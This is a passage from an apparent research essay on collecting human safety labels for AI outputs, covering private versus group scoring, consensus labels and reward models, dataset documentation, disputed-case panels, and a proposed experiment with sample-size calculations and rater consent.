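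They also propose a more direct test, comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. If stress changed a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.65, about 170 independent comparisons in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. More would be needed if the same people made repeated comparisons. A well-run experiment that found no change would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, at least for that kind and duration of stress.

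### What consensus labels leave out

Merging labels can also change the training signal, even if no labeller is strained. Suppose five labellers independently prefer B to A, each with probability 0.73. Their majority will prefer B with probability 0.88. A reward model fitted to many such majority verdicts would learn a reward difference of about 1.95 instead of 1, a bigger stretch than in the opening example.

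After a vote, the developer can still look at the five individual answers. If the labellers discuss the item before recording anything, their initial private answers are lost, and group polarization may also have shifted the verdict. Saving each person's score after the discussion does not recover the original spread of answers.

Keeping every label is not enough to capture disagreement if the reward model gives each response a single score. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar score differences between paired responses whether or not labellers had agreed on the pair, even after training on all the individual labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores instead. A response that everyone rates 2 has the same average as one that half the labellers rate 0 and half rate 4, but a developer may want to treat the second more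 cautiously. Siththaranjan's team tested the approach on data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Penalizing responses with widely spread scores made the model much less likely to favour harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Evidence from classifiers is mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find arguments with an unstated part. Training on the spread of labels instead of the majority raised the share of implicit cases found from 0.608 to 0.706, though the training objective changed too. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found no reliable benefit on disputed posts in a hate speech dataset. A model with a separate part for each annotator did worse on those posts, perhaps because the researchers averaged the parts'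 predictions. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, richer labels affected which comments the models and annotators agreed on more than their overall level of agreement.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), which examined ratings of cyberbullying, points out that two models can be equally accurate against majority labels but differ greatly in how well they match the full spread of ratings. A developer who tests only against majority labels would not see the disagreement among raters that the consensus labels had removed.

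### Consensus under a written policy

The spread of opinions is less useful when the question has a right answer under a written policy. If a rule bans instructions for making explosives, a labeller who misses such instructions has made a mistake, and a model should not learn it.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish labelling that surveys people's beliefs from labelling that applies one specified belief. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets.

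| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters agreed far more when they had detailed guidelines than when they had a short definition, so asking them to apply a policy is not enough unless the policy settles the difficult cases. High agreement does not show that the policy is wise, but people can read a written policy and challenge it, which they cannot do with an unrecorded consensus.

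*CoPE* (2025) describes a labelling model that depends on this kind of consensus. Its developers revised each policy until agreement between labellers reached at least 0.9. They also trained the model on contradictory policies that required different labels for the same content, so it had to apply the policy it was given instead of relying on a general sense of what seems offensive. Inconsistent labels would have made this training less effective.

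Private disagreement is still useful while developers are writing a policy. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses split votes to find cases that may need an expert or clearer wording. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous policies and differing values. A developer can correct a mistake and rewrite an ambiguous rule. If labellers understand the rule but disagree because their values differ, a consensus label records the developer's choice between those values, and the reward model will learn that choice as if everyone had agreed.

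## Collection protocols that the evidence supports

If everyone scores an item before the team discusses it, the team keeps a record of what each member thought alone. Most of the protocol below follows from that order, but some steps have much better support than others. In the table, "direct" means that researchers varied the step while people judged harmful or offensive content. "Indirect" means that the evidence comes from other kinds of judgment or covers only part of the step. "Caution" means that nobody appears to have tested the step, but it takes little effort and guards against a plausible error.

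| Step | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each labeller first gives a private score | Indirect | Estimates and online votes shifted when people saw those of others |
| The scale has written anchors and examples | Indirect | Ratings on a bounded scale were much steadier than dollar awards |
| Question order and item order vary at random | Direct for questions, indirect for items | Layout changed the share of offensive labels by up to 7.4 points |
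| Distress and harm have separate questions | Indirect | Paraphrasing comments lowered hatefulness ratings without improving mood |
| Discussion starts only after the scores are locked | Indirect | Mock juries moved away from their members' private ratings |
| The database keeps scores from before and after discussion | Caution | Nobody can measure a shift without both |
| Each label carries a record of its conditions | Caution | Agreement statistics cannot reveal a bias that everyone shares |
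| Peer support leaves scores out | Caution | Company may relieve stress and change judgments at the same time |

### Carrying out the steps

Private scoring needs little equipment. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which examined chatbots' replies to deluded and distressed users, five annotators each used their own link to a browser tool that asked one question at a time. Labellers should also know that colleagues will not see their first scores, because the students in Zurich seem to have become more cautious when they expected an audience. Other knowledge can also influence scores. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) did not tell annotators which model had written each response, and never had them score responses to their own prompts.

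That study also described every point on its five-point scale, from no harm to severe and potentially irreversible harm. Written descriptions may not be enough to make ratings consistent, though. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four annotators ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (ρ = 0.99), but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Adding an example output for each point might help, much as a reference tone helps people rate loudness. But the examples would also teach labellers the developer's standard for each rating, which is a drawback if the developer wants to learn the labellers' own standards.

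The instructions must specify what annotators are scoring. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) told its annotators to read the user's request but score only the safety of the response. Without such an instruction, an annotator may rate a polite refusal as unsafe because the request was appalling.

Randomizing the order of questions spreads an order effect evenly across groups of items but does not remove it. The number of screens should be the same for every rater, since Kern and colleagues found that varying it also changed the labels.

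A form could ask "How upsetting was this to read?" to measure distress and "How much damage could this response do?" to measure harm. The distress question may draw labellers' attention to their feelings and so change the harm score. A developer can check for this by leaving the distress question out for a random half of the items and comparing the harm scores.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) shows how to store both rounds. Groups of three language models rated research papers privately, discussed them until they agreed, and then rated them privately again. Keeping all three sets of answers let the researchers separate the effect of combining opinions from the effect of discussion. Across 600 discussions, the consensus was more accurate than the average of the group's opening ratings (d = 0.25), and the private ratings also improved. Models may respond to arguments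 very differently from people, so only the design carries over to human teams.

A useful log would record the time, the item's position in the queue, the version of the form and guidelines, who was present, which scores the labeller had seen, and whether anyone had discussed the item. Such a log can identify people, so the released version should use codes instead of names. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, leaves annotators' identities and free-text comments out of its released files.

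The log becomes more useful if some items have labels from a second condition. A developer whose labellers work in teams could have people working alone re-rate a random 5% of the items. Language models would be a poor substitute for these people. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, any two models labelled 10% to 20% of samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, differently, so the measured bias would depend on which model the developer chose.

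Peer support is hardest to separate from scoring, because people who have had a bad day want to talk about what they read. One option is to form support groups from labellers with different queues, so that they can describe an item to colleagues who will never score it. They might still adopt one another's general strictness, but recording meeting dates in the log could make this detectable. Confidentiality agreements should allow these conversations. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reports that online workers often have to sign agreements that stop them from discussing disturbing material, even to get support.

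### What dataset papers disclose

Recent papers often report that annotators worked independently, but this can mean very different things. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), nine people in each language group rated every response without knowing which model had produced it. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), two annotators labelled responses separately, but only 45 of the 450 responses had labels from both. The annotators then settled their disagreements by discussion, and the analyses used the labels they agreed on.

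In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), three annotators worked "independently" but could discuss doubtful cases as they went. Each labelled 800 of the 2,400 responses, so apparently only one person labelled each response. Without overlap, nobody could measure whether the discussions had made the annotators' judgments more similar.

Adjudication can also hide disagreement. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a senior reviewer decided the final labels. In *DisaBench*, annotators agreed only modestly on whether a response was harmful (average pairwise kappa of 0.31), and adjudication then gave all 525 prompt-response pairs a final label. Someone who downloads only the final labels cannot tell which were contested.

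Díaz and colleagues offer a list of questions for documenting datasets. It covers the risks to annotators, their channels for communicating with the developer, and the relation between individual answers and final labels. It does not cover whether annotators could see one another's answers or talk to one another, so a developer could answer every question honestly and still leave out the rating conditions. Asking who could communicate with whom, and what each annotator had seen before scoring, would fill most of this gap.

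### A three-stage scheme for toxic speech

*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) describes its labelling procedure in enough detail to show where the labels could have been influenced. The researchers, most of them at Meta, labelled 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish themselves, with three annotators per language.

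1. Each annotator answered "yes", "no" or "cannot say" when asked whether a clip contained toxic language.
2. The researchers calculated the majority answer for each clip. Each annotator then reviewed these answers alone and flagged any she disagreed with.
3. The annotators for each language discussed the flagged clips and those on which all three had given different answers. Whoever had flagged a clip explained why, and the group tried to reach a consensus.

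The annotators had influenced one another before the open discussion, which came last. They met frequently during the first stage to discuss problem cases and refine the guidelines, so some of their initial labels may reflect those meetings. In the second stage, they saw the majority answer, which is a form of visible score.

All three annotators initially agreed on 66% of the clips, and exactly two agreed on another 32%. Only 7% of clips went to group discussion. Even if all of these were two-to-one splits, the outvoted annotator did not contest the majority answer in more than three quarters of such splits. Outvoted annotators may have noticed their own mistakes, decided that the clip wasn't worth an argument, or deferred to their two colleagues.

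A small change to the second stage would help distinguish these explanations. When the software shows annotators the split clips again, it could hide the majority answer for a random half of the clips. Comparing how often outvoted annotators change their minds with and without that answer would show how much it influences them.

Parts of the scheme are worth copying. The annotators tried out the interface on 20 clips and discarded those labels, and a developer could confine all discussion of the guidelines to such practice items. The group could also record "no consensus", as it did for the toxicity of eight clips, so nobody had to give in to finish the task. Bell and colleagues wanted one careful label per clip for testing software, and group review suits that purpose better than it would suit a survey of opinion.

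### Sending disputed cases to a panel

Having several people review every item takes a lot of work. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for volunteer moderators on Reddit that reserves group review for cases likely to divide the team. A language model trained on past decisions predicts how each moderator would vote on a comment, and the system recommends a panel if the predictions are split. Panel members cannot see earlier votes until they have cast their own.

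In simulations, each panel added a second vote and, if it differed from the first, a third. The simulations used a public dataset of 107,620 comments with five toxicity ratings each, and measured how often the final decision matched the majority of the five ratings. Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel worked nearly as well as sending all of them. In a smaller dataset, where 34 online workers applied a real forum's rule against rudeness, the system had to send about 60% to a panel.

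The best strategy chose comments on which the first moderator's decision differed from the predicted majority, rather than the most divisive comments. Suppose a share $p$ of moderators would remove a comment, but the first one keeps it. The next two votes reverse that decision with probability $p^2$, which is 64% if $p$ is 0.8 but only 30% if $p$ is 0.55. A panel is therefore better at correcting an unusual decision than at settling a question on which the team is evenly divided.

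These figures measure consistency with the majority, so they do not show that panels make better decisions. They do suggest that developers should not rely on labellers to notice which items are contentious. The online workers were 62% accurate at predicting whether a comment would divide other people, about the same as the model. Most of the eight moderators the researchers interviewed also thought disagreements were rare, and one admitted that colleagues seldom learn of a decision.

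The system hides real votes but shows moderators predicted ones. In a trial with six moderators, three said the predictions did not sway their preference for removing or keeping a comment. But one moderator said that, if unsure when the model was fairly certain, they "would probably just go with what the model predicts". A labelling team could use the predictions to select items for panels, then hide the predictions until everyone has voted.

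### Applying one policy or recording many opinions

Whether a team should resolve disagreements between raters depends on the purpose of the labels. Röttger and colleagues call labelling descriptive when it surveys raters' own beliefs, and prescriptive when raters apply one belief that the developer has written down. They consider neither approach better in general, but argue that developers should choose one deliberately. Otherwise a dataset may neither represent people's opinions nor apply a policy consistently.

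*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most hate speech datasets should ideally be prescriptive, because most exist to train or test classifiers, which requires consistent labels. Many nevertheless use loose definitions that unintentionally let annotators' personal opinions affect the labels. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends the prescriptive approach for building a moderation system.

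Díaz and colleagues put more weight on the risk that merging labels for consistency will exclude the views of minority annotators. Labellers also still have to interpret a written policy. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people judged each item with the relevant safety rule in front of them. Their individual verdicts matched the dataset's labels on only 72.6% of model responses, although the researchers deliberately made these responses difficult.

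Descriptive labelling requires many people because it measures a range of opinion. The standard error of the estimated share who find an output harmful can be as high as 22 percentage points with five randomly chosen labellers, and as high as 5 points with 100. Descriptive labels also make it hard to tell a sincere minority opinion from a misreading.

These purposes call for different group procedures.

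| Procedure | Descriptive labelling | Prescriptive labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Group practice session | Explain the form, but not which answers to give | Teach the policy with worked examples |
| Showing the majority answer | Avoid it | Use it after private labelling, as a prompt to check for mistakes |
| Discussion after private scores | Collect reasons, and keep the first scores as the data | Find mistakes and unclear rules |
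| Disputed items | Collect more private ratings | Send them to a panel or a policy specialist |
| Joint verdict | Avoid it | Use it if the policy settles the case; otherwise revise the policy |

In *Judgment Sieve*, small groups write guidelines for other people to follow alone, a method that suits prescriptive labelling. A developer can also collect both kinds of label on one form by asking a policy question and an open question about severity. Labellers should then lock both answers before discussing either, because arguing about whether an output breaks a rule will probably affect how harmful it seems.

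 Severity scores usually suit the descriptive approach, because few policies specify how much worse one harmful output is than another.

### An experiment on rating alone and in company

The protocol would have firmer support if researchers gave everyone the same harmful outputs and randomly assigned people to different amounts of contact. For example, they could put participants into groups of five and assign each group to one of four conditions.

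| Condition | Setting | Between the first and final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Solitude | Separate rooms | Each person looks at the output again |
| Silent company | One room, with the same output on every screen and the screens hidden from others | Each person looks at the output again |
| Visible scores | Separate rooms | Each person sees the other four first scores |
| Deliberation | Separate rooms, connected by a voice call | Each person sees the scores, and the group talks |

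Everyone would score each output twice, because people may change their minds on a second look even when alone. Participants in the deliberation condition would talk by voice call, so that the conversation is the only difference from the visible-scores condition. All participants would come to the same building and use the same form. The order of outputs would vary between groups but not within them, since people rating in silent company have to see the same output at the same time.

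Twenty outputs at three minutes each would fill two half-hour sessions. They should range from harmless to severe, so that the researchers can tell whether a condition makes scores harsher overall or pushes them toward both ends of the scale. Perhaps eight could be policy items, for which specialists outside the experiment had separately agreed on the correct label. The researchers should choose policy items that some people get wrong in a pilot, because no condition can improve accuracy if everyone is already right.

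The main outcomes would be the mean severity score, extremity, accuracy on the policy items, and distress before and after each session. If seeing other labellers' scores increased extremity as much as deliberation did, social comparison would look like the better explanation of group polarization. If sitting with others in silence reduced distress without affecting scores or accuracy, developers could let labellers share a room with less concern about affecting the data.

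### Sample size

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d = 0.3$ standard deviations between two conditions, with the usual 5% significance threshold. If the labellers are independent, each condition needs

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.3^2} \approx 175$$

people. With groups of five and an intraclass correlation of 0.2 (the correlation between members' scores), the correction for correlated labellers multiplies that number by

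$$1+(5-1)\times 0.2 = 1.8$$

This gives about 315 people, or 63 groups, per condition. People who rate alone have no contact with each other, so 175 would be enough for that condition. The whole experiment would need about 1,120 people.

The correlation is an assumption, and discussion will probably produce a higher one. At 0.6, deliberation would need 595 people, so a pilot should estimate the correlation separately for each condition. Comparing all three social conditions with solitude also creates three chances of a false positive. A standard correction for this raises the required sample sizes from 175 to about 233 people and from 315 to about 420.

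Even then, the experiment could miss effects as small as some found in earlier research. Suppose labellers' average scores on a scale from 0 to 4 have a standard deviation of 0.5. The mock juries' shift on severe cases, about 0.1 points on that scale, would then be 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting it would take roughly 700 people per condition in groups of five. Detecting the 0.03-point change among friends viewing negative pictures would take nearly 8,000. Finding no difference with silent company could rule out a large effect but not one that small, though such a small effect would rarely matter to a developer.

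The experiment would be more efficient if everyone first rated ten other outputs alone. If those ratings correlated at 0.6 with the later ones, adjusting for them would reduce the number of independent labellers needed by about 36%, from 175 to 112. The reduction for groups is harder to predict.

### Consent, opting out and exposure

Before agreeing to take part, participants need to know what kinds of material they will see, and they should be able to skip an output, take a break or stop without losing pay. *AgentBoundary* reminded annotators that they could skip or flag items. The dataset released with *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) opens only after the viewer accepts a content warning, and an experiment could begin with a similar screen. No experiment appears to have shown how long people can safely rate harmful outputs, so limits on exposure are only a precaution. Holding the two half-hour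 sessions on different days would be a simple one.

Protocols should explicitly promise raters full pay even if they skip items. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of online workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid, so many may doubt that they can skip without losing pay. Stopping can also be embarrassing in front of a group. A private button that ends the session for one person and sends the others a neutral message would make stopping easier.

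Skipped items can bias the results. Suppose a fifth of participants would give a severe output a 4 and the rest would give it a 3, for an average of 3.2. If the first group skips the output because it is too upsetting, the average drops to 3.0. If people feel less able to skip when others are present, the presence of others will appear to make ratings harsher even though nobody's opinion has changed. Researchers should report skips for each condition and calculate how much the missing scores could change the result.

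Participants should also be able to withdraw their data later. The consent form should explain that, in the deliberation condition, the researchers can delete a participant's scores but cannot undo her influence on the four people who heard her arguments.
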